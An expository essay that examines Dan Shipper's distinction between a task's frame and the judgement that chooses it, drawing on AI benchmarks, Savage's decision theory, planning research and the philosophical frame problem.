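# Frame and framer: formalised tasks, the judgement that chooses them, and what this means for machine intelligence

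## The distinction and the argument that rests on it

The distinction between a frame and a framer is the distinction between doing a task and deciding which task to do. For example, the manager of a clinic where one in five patients misses their appointment asks an assistant to write text-message reminders, and tells him the job will be finished when the figure falls below one in ten. Anyone can check how well the assistant does this. But the manager had already decided that missed appointments were the problem, that forgetfulness caused them, and that one in ten would be good enough. She could be wrong about all of this. Perhaps patients miss appointments because the bus to the clinic stopped running, and the reminders go to people who already remember.

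The *situation* is everything about a circumstance that could bear on what to do, whether or not anyone has stated it. At the clinic, it includes the bus, the price of prescriptions, and much that nobody there has thought about. A *frame* is a definite task that somebody picks out from a situation. It sets out what is given, what the person or machine doing the task may do, and what counts as success. The *framer* is whoever or whatever chooses the frame and can revise it, as the manager could after hearing about the bus. A *specification* is the explicit statement of a frame, which the manager produces when she writes the task down. For an AI system, the specification may be a prompt (the instructions given to a language model), a suite of tests that a program has to pass, or a marking scheme.

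*Judgement* is the ability to tell what matters in a particular situation when no stated rule settles it. *Optimisation* is the search for whatever scores highest on a given measure. The assistant optimises when he tries twenty wordings and keeps the one that brings in the most patients, and a company optimises when it trains a model until its score on some test goes up. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

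Under these definitions, the framer doesn't have to be human, or even a different being from the one who does the task. The assistant would be doing some of the framing himself if he told the manager that reminders were a waste of time.

The word "frame" has other technical uses. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Marvin Minsky used it for a data structure that represents a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. A mind or program calls up this structure from memory and adjusts it to the facts. In psychology, a framing effect is a change in people's choices when the same options are worded differently. The frame problem, from logic and philosophy, is the puzzle of how an agent can tell what an action leaves unchanged, or what is relevant, without checking everything.

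### Shipper's argument

Dan Shipper drew the contrast between frame and framer in *After Automation*, an essay Every published on 21 May 2026. Shipper is chief executive of Every, which he and Nathan Baschez launched in 2020 as a bundle of business newsletters. According to Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief*, Every is now a company of roughly thirty people that publishes on AI, reviews new models to which the laboratories give it early access, and sells its journalism with an email assistant, a file organiser, a writing tool and a dictation app for $20 a month. Garfinkle's *Every raises $17.5 million at $110 million valuation* (2026) reports its latest funding round.

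So Shipper has a commercial stake in a future where skilled people work alongside AI and pay for advice on how to do it. That stake matters more for his evidence, which comes mostly from his own firm, Every, than for his argument, whose premises anyone can inspect. The firm automated whatever it could and still doubled its staff within about a year, and Shipper takes this as a sign that automation creates work for experts. But when Casey Newton of Platformer asked him about the hiring, he granted that the company's growth was part of the explanation. The headcount of one growing company can't show how much of the new work came from automation.

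Shipper's larger thesis is about employment. Language models learn from what experts have already produced, which makes that existing expertise cheap. People then use it everywhere, the results start to look alike, and demand rises for experts who can fit the work to the particular case. His argument about frames answers the objection that models keep improving and will soon do this fitting too, which benchmark scores seem to support. He had already criticised such readings of benchmarks in Every's *Smuggled Intelligence* (2025), with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, as his main example. The steps of the argument are as follows.

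1. To measure how well a system does something, an evaluator has to fix a problem: the materials, the instructions and the way of scoring.
2. A fixed problem is partial. It leaves out much of the situation from which it came.
3. A fixed problem gives optimisation something to work on, so systems can keep getting better at it.
4. The choice of which problem to fix lies outside the problem.
5. Therefore a high score shows that a system has mastered the frame, and shows nothing about the framer.

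Shipper compresses the first half of this into a phrase: frames are "frozen, partial, and therefore optimizable".

The claim that measurement needs a fixed problem is hard to dispute. Comparing two systems' scores means little unless both faced the same task, and even a benchmark that generates new questions for every run has a fixed rule for generating and marking them. Frames are partial almost by definition, because each one is a selection from a situation. Shipper adds that anyone who starts listing everything in the situation has only started another frame. But some omissions matter more than others. Leaving the weather and the time of day out of a chess problem doesn't affect the solver, whereas leaving the bus out of the clinic's reminder task was a serious omission.

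The "therefore" in Shipper's phrase depends on the frame being frozen, not on its being partial. A fixed measure gives a search a consistent direction in which to improve. A measure that captured everything anyone cared about would be just as optimisable, and optimising it would be entirely welcome. Partiality explains why a system can reach the top of a measure and still miss what people wanted from it.

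Defining a problem precisely does not guarantee that anyone will solve it, either. Fermat's last theorem was a definite problem for more than three hundred years before anyone proved it. Shipper's claim that whatever is definite enough to point at is "concrete enough to climb" is therefore a bet on how well current training methods work. Recent experience favours the bet. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), coding agents rewrite a failing program. Shipper guessed that models would reach the human range within a year, and one did so nineteen days later.

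Shipper drew an odd consequence from this in *Transcript*, an interview with Every's chief operating officer Brandon Gell a day after the essay came out. He told Gell that anything a person names as the thing he can do and a model cannot will turn out to be wrong, because once somebody has specified it, a model can get better at it. There is some truth in that, but if every example of the framer's advantage stops being true once somebody states it, then no example can support or refute the thesis that some advantage always remains, and the thesis has to rest on general reasoning.

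The argument therefore depends heavily on the step about choice, which is weaker than it looks. The choice of a problem lies outside that problem but may be part of another one. An evaluator can give a system the clinic's records, ask which of ten possible projects the manager should take up, and score the answer. Shipper accepts this. He expects the next version of his own benchmark to test whether a model can decide when a rewrite is needed at all, and he expects models to become good at it. "Outside" therefore means outside a particular frame, and each time evaluators enlarge the frame, they bring in some of what was outside before. Some choice always remains at the next level up, since somebody set the larger test, but the premises don't specify who.

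The essay moves between two readings of its conclusion. The modest reading is that a score does not show whether a system can choose problems well, and the strong reading is that the system cannot. Shipper states the modest reading when he writes that a score shows how a model performs inside a frame that people supplied. He is closer to the strong one when he says of the climbing model that "it has caught the frame, not the framer". The premises support only the modest reading, just as an examination that never tests French gives no reason to think that the candidates cannot speak it.

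Even the modest reading applies to a claim that OpenAI has made. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of September 2026, credits the model with unmatched "judgment" in demanding professional work, a claim that needs a different kind of support than a score. The announcement also includes a remark from the makers of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark that the model had effectively reached human parity on it, but they were speaking only of their own benchmark.

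How much of Shipper's thesis about employment holds up is a separate question. Narayanan (2026), who leads a Princeton team that studies how to evaluate AI agents, reaches a similar view in *What will be left for us to work on?*. He told a machine-learning conference in July that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects jobs to change radically. *Automation's Asymptote*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, is less reassuring. It grants that Shipper gives a reason to doubt the gloomiest forecasts, but adds that people could stay in the loop while the economics of being there get worse, which the argument about frames doesn't rule out because it doesn't address wages.

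### Three claims in one

Shipper draws on more than the numbered steps to get from "the score does not show it" to "the gap will last". His essay makes three separate claims, and it is easy to answer one with evidence that bears only on another.

- **The empirical claim:** present AI systems are worse at choosing problems than at solving the ones they are given.
- **The logical claim:** a score on a task does not measure the choice of that task.
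- **The claim about ends:** only a being that wants something for itself can choose what matters.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose today's systems choose problems badly only because nobody tells them about things like the bus. Then the empirical claim is true, better information would fix the fault, and the claim about ends may well be false. Or suppose some system was brilliant at choosing the right problems and wanted nothing for itself. That would refute both the empirical claim and the claim about ends, but its benchmark scores would still not measure this talent, consistent with the logical claim. Finally, suppose present systems had wants of their own and chose well because of them. The claim about ends could then be true and the empirical claim false. The logical claim, taken strictly, holds in all three cases because it follows from what a benchmark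 is, so it is no evidence for which case is the actual one.

Only experiments can settle the empirical claim, and a new model could change the answer. In a good experiment, the experimenter would give a system a situation with no task in it (the clinic's records, the complaints, the bus timetable) and ask what, if anything, needs doing. The experimenter would then compare the system's answer with the answers of people who know the place or, better still, with what happened when somebody acted on the system's answer. The question "what needs doing?" is itself a minimal frame, but it leaves nearly all of the choosing to the system.

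Every's review of a new Anthropic model, *Claude Fable 5 Is the Best Coding Model in the World*, falls well short of such an experiment. It reports the impressions of seven people who used the model for about a week, and its evidence is mixed. From hundreds of survey responses and the company's web statistics, the model produced a report that identified the biggest obstacle to turning visitors into customers and proposed a test that nobody else on the team had suggested. This looks like framing, which counts against the empirical claim, but it counts for less than it might because somebody had decided to ask for the report and the review does not include the test's outcome. The reviewers also concluded that the main limit on what the model could do was the quality of the user's own framing and checking, which supports the claim.

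ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a controlled test. It puts an agent in an unfamiliar game-like environment, where it has to explore and work out the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% when run in software that preserved its reasoning between requests, and that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This is strong evidence that a system can find an unstated goal, but the designers had already chosen that goal. The clinic manager has no preset right answer to find and has to decide what would count as one.

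The logical claim can be established without an experiment. Every system that sits a benchmark receives the same task, so differences in how well the systems would have chosen the task cannot affect their scores. The same holds for people sitting an examination. Taken literally, though, the fifth step goes too far in claiming that a score shows nothing about the framer. Shipper makes the more careful claim that the score "does not tell us that the model has become us". A score can be evidence about an ability it does not measure, unless that ability is statistically independent of the one it does measure. In human engineers the two abilities are probably correlated, since someone who has carried out several big rewrites has usually lived through one that should never have been started. A model may have learned to do rewrites without that experience. Researchers could find out whether the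 abilities are correlated in models by scoring many systems on both.

The claim about ends depends on what choosing is, and no benchmark result bears directly on it. A trustee who manages an estate for a child decides every day what matters for that child, and wants none of it for herself. Defenders of the claim can answer that she has wants of her own elsewhere in her life and understands the child's through them. Shipper defines artificial general intelligence as an agent that it makes economic sense to keep running all the time, and he concedes that such an agent would choose frames and change them freely. He therefore needs the claim about ends to argue that the framer would still be a human being, since the agent would choose frames only in pursuit of a goal that somebody had given it. He contrasts the agent with a toddler, who wants things without anyone's prompting.

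In the interview with Gell, however, Shipper attributes the lasting gap to the companies' incentives. He argues that they build agents to do what people want, and would not build a system they expected to decide what is valuable without looking back to people. This forecast about the industry could prove right even if the claim about ends is false. It also supports a different conclusion, since a machine that waits for instructions because its makers prefer it that way might be able to choose for itself. The gap between it and the framer would then lie in what the machine is permitted to do.

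## How a situation is turned into a task

Turning a situation into a task takes at least four choices. When the clinic manager ordered text-message reminders, she chose which facts counted, including the record of missed appointments but not the bus timetable. She chose which actions were available, letting her assistant reword a message but not move an appointment. She chose to define success as fewer than one in ten appointments missed. That figure is a proxy for sick people seeing a doctor, and an assistant could also reach it by removing unreliable patients from the clinic's list. Finally, she chose when to stop. She had already stopped asking why patients stay away, and her assistant would stop once the figure was low enough.

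These choices depend on one another. If the manager hears about the bus, hiring a minibus becomes a possible action, and she may then prefer to count patients who reached a doctor rather than wasted appointments.

### States, acts and consequences

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard account of a decision after somebody has made these choices in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954). A *state* is one way the world might be, a *consequence* is something that might happen to the person deciding, and an *act* attaches a consequence to every state. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) goes through his best-known example, in which a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, unbroken on the table.

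| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

Savage proved a theorem about people whose preferences among acts satisfy certain postulates, which amount roughly to a demand for consistency. If such a person has preferences over a rich enough set of acts, there is a probability $P$ for the states and a number $U$, the *utility*, for each consequence, such that the person always prefers the act $f$ with the higher expected utility:

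$$EU(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(f(s))$$

The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so a utility of 5 has meaning only in comparison with other utilities on the same scale.

Somebody has to choose the rows and columns before any of this arithmetic can start. In the omelet problem, somebody decided that the freshness of the egg was the only uncertainty worth a column, and left out whether anyone was hungry. A cook who had thought only of using the egg or throwing it away could weigh that gamble perfectly and still do worse than a cook who had thought of the saucer, and his two-row table would contain no sign that a row was missing.

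### When a small world gives the right answer

Savage called a simplified problem of this kind a *small world*. Each of its states combines many states of the full problem. "The egg is good" covers both the case where the guests are on their way and the case where they have cancelled. The outcome "six-egg omelet" is therefore less definite than it looks, because its value depends on whether the guests are coming.

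A small world gives the same answer as the full one if the numbers in it correctly summarise what it leaves out. The probability of each bundle $B$ has to be the total probability of the full states inside it. The utility of an act's consequence in that bundle has to be the average of the utilities it covers, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$u(f,B) = \sum_{s \in B} P(s \mid B)\,U(f(s))$$

Multiplying each $u(f,B)$ by $P(B)$ and summing gives exactly the expected utility of $f$ in the full problem. Every act therefore keeps its value, however coarse the bundles are. Small errors are also harmless, as long as they don't change which act ranks highest.

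This is reassuring about leaving details out, but to check that a utility is the right average, someone has to look at the same details the small world was meant to leave out. Savage claimed only to "make some progress" on criteria for constructing small worlds.

His theory has another problem. He assumes that each consequence has the same utility whatever the state, and his proof needs an act that would produce that consequence in every state. As Gaifman and Liu point out, the cook then has to rank impossible outcomes, such as a good six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg, alongside possible ones. They prove that a much weaker assumption is enough for acts with finitely many consequences. This makes the theory more realistic about what a person can conceive, but the person still has to supply the list of acts.

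### Rewrite, patch or delete

Suppose a team's program keeps crashing because of one badly written feature. The engineers compare rewriting the feature, which has an expected value of 5, with patching it, which has an expected value of 4, and decide to rewrite it.

Then somebody asks whether anyone uses the feature, and the team puts the chance that nobody does at 50%. If nobody uses it, the rewrite is worth −1, because it takes weeks of work and benefits no user. The patch is worth 4 either way, because it stops the crashes with little work. The expected value of the rewrite is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2, so the team should patch. The original 5 was correct for a feature that people use, but the team mistakenly treated it as the average over both cases.

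Now somebody suggests deleting the feature. Deleting it is worth 0 if people use it and 9 if they don't, because the crashes stop and nobody has to maintain the code again.

| Act | People use the feature | Nobody uses it | Expected value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Patch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Delete | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

Deleting the feature is better than rewriting or patching it, but the team would not have found that option by improving its estimates for the other two. Even with perfect estimates, the engineers would have patched the feature and had every reason to think they had been careful.

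How much the new column and row matter depends on the probability that people use the feature. The team should rewrite the feature if that probability is above five in six, delete it if the probability is below five in nine, and patch it in between. An engineer who is nearly certain that people depend on the feature loses nothing by ignoring the new column and row.

The example also shows why it is hard to know when to stop thinking. Suppose the team could check the usage records before deciding. The original comparison assumed that people use the feature, so there the check is worth nothing. If the engineers doubt that assumption but consider only a rewrite or a patch, the check lets them rewrite if people use the feature and patch if not. That averages 4.5 instead of 4, so the check is worth 0.5. If they also consider deletion, they can rewrite if people use the feature and delete it if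 not. That averages 7 instead of 4.5, so the check is worth 2.5. A team can therefore calculate what further inquiry is worth, but the answer depends on options it may not have thought of yet.

Loui (1989), in *Defeasible Decisions*, makes this point against Savage with an example about a work trip. Renting an Alfa Romeo is worth 10 if the department pays, which has a probability of 0.4, and −1 if it doesn't. The expected value is 3.4, against 2 for an economy car. Then the traveller considers how the head of department will react. The values drop to 8 and −4, which lowers the expected value to 0.8 and makes the economy car the better choice. On the view that Loui attributes to Savage, this can't happen, because the numbers already reflect even the considerations that nobody has spelled out. Loui calls this kind of change "a fact of life". Both can be right, since Savage described an ideal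 reasoner and Loui described one with limited time.

Loui treats each analysis as an argument that a fuller analysis may defeat. The reasoner must then decide how long to go on, but deciding well would take more reasoning, which raises the same question again. Loui calls this Hamlet's problem. He ends the regress by giving up on finding the best possible stopping point, writing that at some level "one has to take one's chances."

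### How far Savage meant his theory to reach

Savage expressed the contrast with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it," which his son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). His theory follows the first. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the proverbs to define a world as small if you can always look before you leap, and large if it has some bridges that you cannot cross until you come to them.

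Binmore (2017) says in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world. In his account, the postulates apply only after a person has imagined what she might learn, noticed how she would judge each case, and revised her judgements until they fit together. Savage revised his own answers this way in Paris, after the economist Maurice Allais showed him that they were inconsistent in a puzzle about gambles. In a large world nobody can finish this process, because nobody can list in advance everything they might learn.

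Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that people construct small worlds, and that an expected-utility analysis is "merely an argument" that compares the problem at hand to a gambler's in a game of pure chance. The comparison may be good or poor. For the rewrite it was poor at first, because a casino gambler knows every bet on offer, while the options for the rewrite were not yet all known.

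Decision theorists distinguished the frame from the choice of frame long before language models existed. This distinction supports the modest reading of Shipper's argument, that an optimal choice within a small world does not prove that the small world was constructed well.

### Ill-structured problems, wicked problems and problem setting

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, asked what a problem needs before a program can work on it. A well-structured problem has a definite test for a solution, and the solver can represent its possible positions and moves. A commission to design a house starts with very little of this, and Simon's architect supplies it from memory as he works. Thinking about the house brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, thinking about the structure brings to mind a roof, and each becomes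 a smaller problem he knows how to tackle.

Simon therefore treated framing as part of solving, and he saw no reason why a machine would need an undiscovered kind of mechanism to do it. This counts against the strong reading of Shipper's conclusion, that a system that solves problems is still not a framer. But Simon's 1973 argument is about what should be possible, and the architect's method can draw only on what is already in his memory or what the client brings to him.

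Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design at Berkeley, were less optimistic in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called the problems of social policy *wicked*, meaning stubborn rather than evil. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no point at which the work is finished. The remedy depends on how the problem is explained. If someone attributes poverty to a lack of jobs, the task is to create jobs, but if they attribute it to poor schooling, the task is to improve schools.

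They add disagreement and irreversibility to Simon's account. The people affected judge success by different standards, so a planner can't look up the right test in memory, and nobody can undo the effects of building a motorway through a neighbourhood. These features come in degrees. A software team can usually restore a deleted feature from a backup, so a bad frame does much less harm there than in city planning.

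Donald Schön studied how professionals work, and in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) he named the activity *problem setting*, by which he meant choosing what to attend to and the context in which to attend to it. In one of his cases, an architecture student is stuck because the building she has in mind won't fit the slope of the site. Her teacher tells her to impose a geometry on the slope, even an arbitrary one, and sketches what would follow from it. If the results are bad, she can drop that geometry.

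Schön's contribution is this trial and response. A practitioner doesn't have to get the frame right before starting, because working within it can show what is wrong with it. The frames that Shipper calls frozen are kept fixed to allow comparison, but a working architect has no such reason to keep a frame unchanged.

### The cockpit door

The response to a danger sometimes comes too late. *Hybrid Human-AI Socio-Technical Environments in the Digital Age* (Fischer, 2026) gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when hijackers got through flimsy, unlocked cockpit doors. Regulators, designers and airlines then aimed to keep intruders out of the cockpit. They required doors that could withstand bullets and blasts, had locks controlled only from inside, and stayed locked throughout the flight.

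On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight left the cockpit to use the toilet. The co-pilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The cockpit door worked as designed. Its designers had set out to keep intruders out, but Fischer argues that their task should have been to keep the cockpit under safe control, whoever was in it.

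The committees could have known the missing fact, since Fischer refers to earlier cases of pilot suicide. He blames the make-up of the expert committees, which had plenty of security specialists and engineers but too little knowledge of aviation psychology. His diagnosis is plausible, but one disaster can't show that the door was a bad decision overall. If a locked-out captain can always open the door, a hijacker can force the captain to open it. A committee that weighed both dangers might have chosen the same lock together with some other protection. Fischer himself raises the worry that stories of this kind depend on hindsight.

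The response to the crash was a rule requiring a flight attendant to enter the cockpit whenever one pilot leaves. The rule keeps the other pilot from being alone, but it relies on the attendant being able to stop a determined pilot.

Fischer thinks a language model with access to accident records and psychiatric research might have helped the committees by raising the possibility. But he also cites an experiment by Shin and colleagues (2025), *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, in which experienced designers got more novel frames from a model than inexperienced designers did. This supports the empirical claim for the models of that time, but newer models need a new test.

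### What the prompt contributes to a score

The Senior Engineer benchmark gives some idea of how much of a result can depend on the framing. It uses a real program, an early version of the writing tool Proof. Shipper had AI write the program from his plain-English instructions, and a senior engineer then had to rescue it. A coding agent receives the program as it was before the rescue, and evaluators compare the agent's work with two rewrites by senior engineers, who also used AI.

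When Every published Shipper's essay in May 2026, the best model score was 62 out of 100, by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, about thirty points ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Human engineers scored in the high 80s or low 90s. A model reached that range less than three weeks later, so the 62 is now interesting mainly for Shipper's account of how he got it.

The writer of the prompt sounds like a frustrated amateur, complaining that the program keeps going down and documents get duplicated, and suspecting that the code is "slop". The writer also asks for a structural rewrite from first principles, identifies live document collaboration as the likely trouble spot, and asks which properties should hold throughout the program. According to Shipper, the score would be lower without these details. It would be close to zero if the prompt were a request to "solve all of the errors that keep popping up", because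 the model would fix the errors one by one and never consider a rewrite. He could also raise the score by naming the files to cut down, or by telling the model to check that everything works before saying it is finished.

These changes correspond to the choices at the clinic. Pointing to document collaboration selects the facts, asking for a rewrite selects the act, and asking for a final check changes the stopping point. On some runs, the evaluators also supply part of the stopping rule by using an automated helper to ask a model whether it has really finished. Similarly, an auditing task in OpenAI's GDPval already specifies the confidence level and sampling criteria.

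A model that is asked to fix errors and fixes them has done what the user asked, but it scores near zero because the marking scheme rewards something else. The score is the same whether the model failed to see that a rewrite was needed or saw this and followed instructions, so it should not be read as a measure of poor judgement. Giving human engineers the same narrow request would help in interpreting the score, since some of them would surely fix only the errors.

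The results also call for caution because they come from one firm's test of one program, and the man who commissioned the faulty code also wrote about the results. A model's best run makes it look better than an average run would. Shipper also acknowledges that he chose a prompt on which current models do badly but can improve, so the steep climb that followed partly reflects his choice of prompt.

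The benchmark doesn't test the decisions that come before a rewrite, so a system could score 100 for rewriting a feature that nobody uses. Shipper lists the questions an engineer would ask: whether to rewrite now, later or never, what to preserve, how to undo the change if it fails, and whether to check how many people use the broken feature and simply delete it.

### Can a theory model the change of frame?

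A decision theorist might reply that Savage's theory was merely incomplete, and that a better theory could include the change of frame. Several economists and philosophers have tried to build one.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) starts from a limitation of ordinary Bayesian learning. A person learns by ruling possibilities out, so the set of possibilities can only shrink, and a possibility with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. But people also discover new possibilities. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but had no idea that the bowls could help spread it.

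Karni and Vierø represent discoveries by building the states out of the acts and consequences a person is aware of. A state specifies which consequence each act would lead to. With two acts and two consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. If the person discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9. If she discovers a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two depending on which consequence the new act would lead to.

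They then prove, from axioms about consistent preferences, how her probabilities should change. When new states appear, the old ones give up probability in proportion, so that the ratio between any two of them stays the same:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s)}{P_{\text{new}}(t)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(s)}{P_{\text{old}}(t)}$$

When a new act splits the old states into groups of new ones, the same rule applies to those groups. The rule is called "reverse Bayesianism" because it resembles ordinary Bayesian updating, which also preserves the probability ratios among the remaining possibilities.

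Suppose the clinic manager had put the chance that patients forget at 60% and the chance that they don't care at 40%. She then hears about the bus and gives that explanation 50%. Under the rule, the others fall to 30% and 20%, keeping their ratio of three to two. This is sensible if the news about the bus gives her no reason to favour one old explanation over the other. But perhaps she suspected indifference only because most of the absent patients came from one district, and the bus used to run there. Then the news removes her reason for suspecting indifference, and its probability should fall below 20%. The rule follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to judge whether the axioms suit the case.

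The manager supplied the 50% for the bus. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of newly discovered events, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply a person's starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence, but the theory still doesn't do the framer's part of the work. In their example, Columbus could prepare for reaching India, turning back or sinking, but a new continent wasn't on his list. The theory describes how he should adjust his beliefs once he has thought of a new continent, but not how he would come to think of it. Similarly, once somebody proposes deletion, the software team should, under the theory, keep its odds on whether people use the feature, but the theory doesn't affect whether anybody will propose it.

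A person can at least leave room for surprises. In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, Savage conceded that nobody can always list every hypothesis, and suggested adding a catch-all, "something else", with only vague probabilities. Karni and Vierø (2014) develop a more formal version, in which people have beliefs about how likely they are to discover consequences they can't yet describe, and assign those consequences a utility. Allowing for surprises in this way could justify keeping money in reserve or choosing a plan that is easy to reverse, but it couldn't justify deleting the feature, because "something else" doesn't specify an action.

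Standards of success can change, just as lists of options can. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a rival to Savage's theory, to people who refine their values as they deliberate. It proves that refining one's values is worthwhile, a counterpart to the theorem that information is worth having. A clinic manager who is unsure what she wants from her appointment system therefore has a formal reason to think about it before she sets a target, but she still has to find the considerations that would refine her view.

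The formal theories thus don't explain how an option is noticed, but nothing in them implies that only people can notice one. An engineer might think of deletion because she once maintained a feature that nobody used, and a program might reach it by listing everything one can do to a piece of code. A program could quickly list ten thousand options, which would almost certainly include the right one, but it would then have to find that one without working out the consequences of all ten thousand.

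## How an agent tells what is relevant

A program that lists ten thousand possible responses to a failing feature still has to work out what each would change. Programs that reason by strict logic turned out to find this hard even for one action, because somebody has to tell them what the action leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who pioneered such programs, described the difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem.

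### What an action leaves unchanged

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty with two rules. Painting an object a certain colour makes it that colour, and moving it to a certain place puts it there. If somebody paints a red object blue in the house and then carries it to the garden, anyone would conclude that there is a blue object in the garden, but the two rules imply only that the object is in the garden. Neither rule excludes the possibility that carrying an object outside changes its colour.

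The obvious repair is to add statements of what doesn't change, which logicians call *frame axioms*. For example, moving an object doesn't change its colour, and painting it doesn't change its position. These two axioms are enough for two actions and two properties, but 50 actions and 200 properties make 10,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes two properties, 100 of the pairs involve a change, and each of the other 9,900 needs an axiom.

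A single default would be much better, namely that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence that the action changed it. Classical logic can't express this default because it is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. But a program that has concluded that the object is still blue should withdraw that conclusion if it learns that the object landed in a pot of red paint. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which a program can draw a conclusion by default and take it back later.

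*Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) uses the Yale shooting problem to show that these logics had their own difficulties. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred, who is alive at the start. By default, living things stay alive and loaded guns stay loaded. If the gun stayed loaded, Fred probably died, which breaks the first default. If Fred survived, the gun probably became unloaded during the wait, which breaks the second. Each story breaks one default, so a logic that only minimises exceptions gives no grounds for preferring the story in which Fred dies. Some researchers fixed this by giving priority to the default that applies earlier in time. Others gave up a default only where there was some reason to think it had failed, and a shooting is a reason to doubt that Fred is still alive.

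Raymond Reiter found a way in 1991 to stay within classical logic. For each property, the programmer writes one statement that covers everything that can change it. For colour, the statement is:

$$\text{Colour}(x,c)\ \text{after}\ a \iff a=\text{Paint}(x,c)\ \text{ or }\ \big[\text{Colour}(x,c)\ \text{before}\ a\ \text{ and }\ a\neq\text{Paint}(x,c')\ \text{for all}\ c'\neq c\big]$$

In words, an object is blue after an action if the action painted it blue, or if it was blue already and the action didn't paint it another colour. The 200 properties now need 200 statements instead of 9,900. But the programmer has to assume that the list of causes is complete, an assumption Lormand calls "implausibly bold". The formula above is wrong, for example, if an object can also change colour by falling into a paint pot.

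The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved", which seems right for the problem's original purpose. A logical program can now reason efficiently about change in a world where somebody has listed the possible causes. This is a small world in Savage's sense, and the clinic manager had trouble because hers did not include the bus.

### Three robots and a bomb

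In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story about three robots to show that a larger difficulty remained. The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

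Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just as R1D1 finishes proving that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. So the designers build R2D1, which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When they shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications, and the bomb goes off again.

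R1D1 has the frame axioms to prove that the walls stay the same colour, but it fails because it spends time on such irrelevant proofs. R2D1 does no better, because it has to consider each implication before it can dismiss it as irrelevant. Dennett used the name "frame problem" for this broader difficulty, although he knew that McCarthy and Hayes had meant something narrower. According to Lormand, Hayes and another AI researcher, Drew McDermott, protested that the philosophers' questions had no connection with the original one. They had a point about the name, because a default that things stay the same removes the need to write out 9,900 axioms but doesn't pick out which of the many true things about a wagon are relevant.

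People manage this all the time. Dennett's example is making a turkey sandwich at midnight and pouring a beer. He has to know that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar can't also spread with the knife, but he doesn't think about either fact. If somebody had told him that the turkey was poisoned, he would have acted differently, so his behaviour is sensitive to a huge number of facts that he doesn't go through one by one. Dennett concluded that anyone who wants to explain thinking, in brains or in machines, faces this problem, and he offered no solution.

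Faster search doesn't remove the puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every web page containing both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second. Somebody still has to realise that the task calls for bananas and mandolins. Another approach, which McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, is to update only the facts that an action obviously affects and leave the rest alone. A robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard updates its records of the cup and the cupboard. If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot's record of the spoon's location is now false. This usually does no harm, but the strategy depends on how well the designer guesses which facts an action affects.

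### Hamlet's problem and the regress of contexts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", two years before Loui used the same name for a decision-maker who can't tell how much analysis is enough. Loui's decision-maker is already weighing up a choice, whereas Fodor's robot is at an earlier stage and doesn't know which of its beliefs to look at. Fodor thought that in principle anything could be relevant to anything else, so the robot can't safely limit the relevant facts in advance. A bus timetable, for example, could explain why medical records are full of missed appointments.

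McDermott replied that people miss things too. A novice at chess overlooks the consequences of a move although every piece is in plain view, so a robot that sometimes stops thinking too early is no worse off than a person. This is a fair standard for robots but, as Fodor answered, it leaves open how to decide when to stop thinking. People usually stop at a sensible point, and nobody had explained how they do it.

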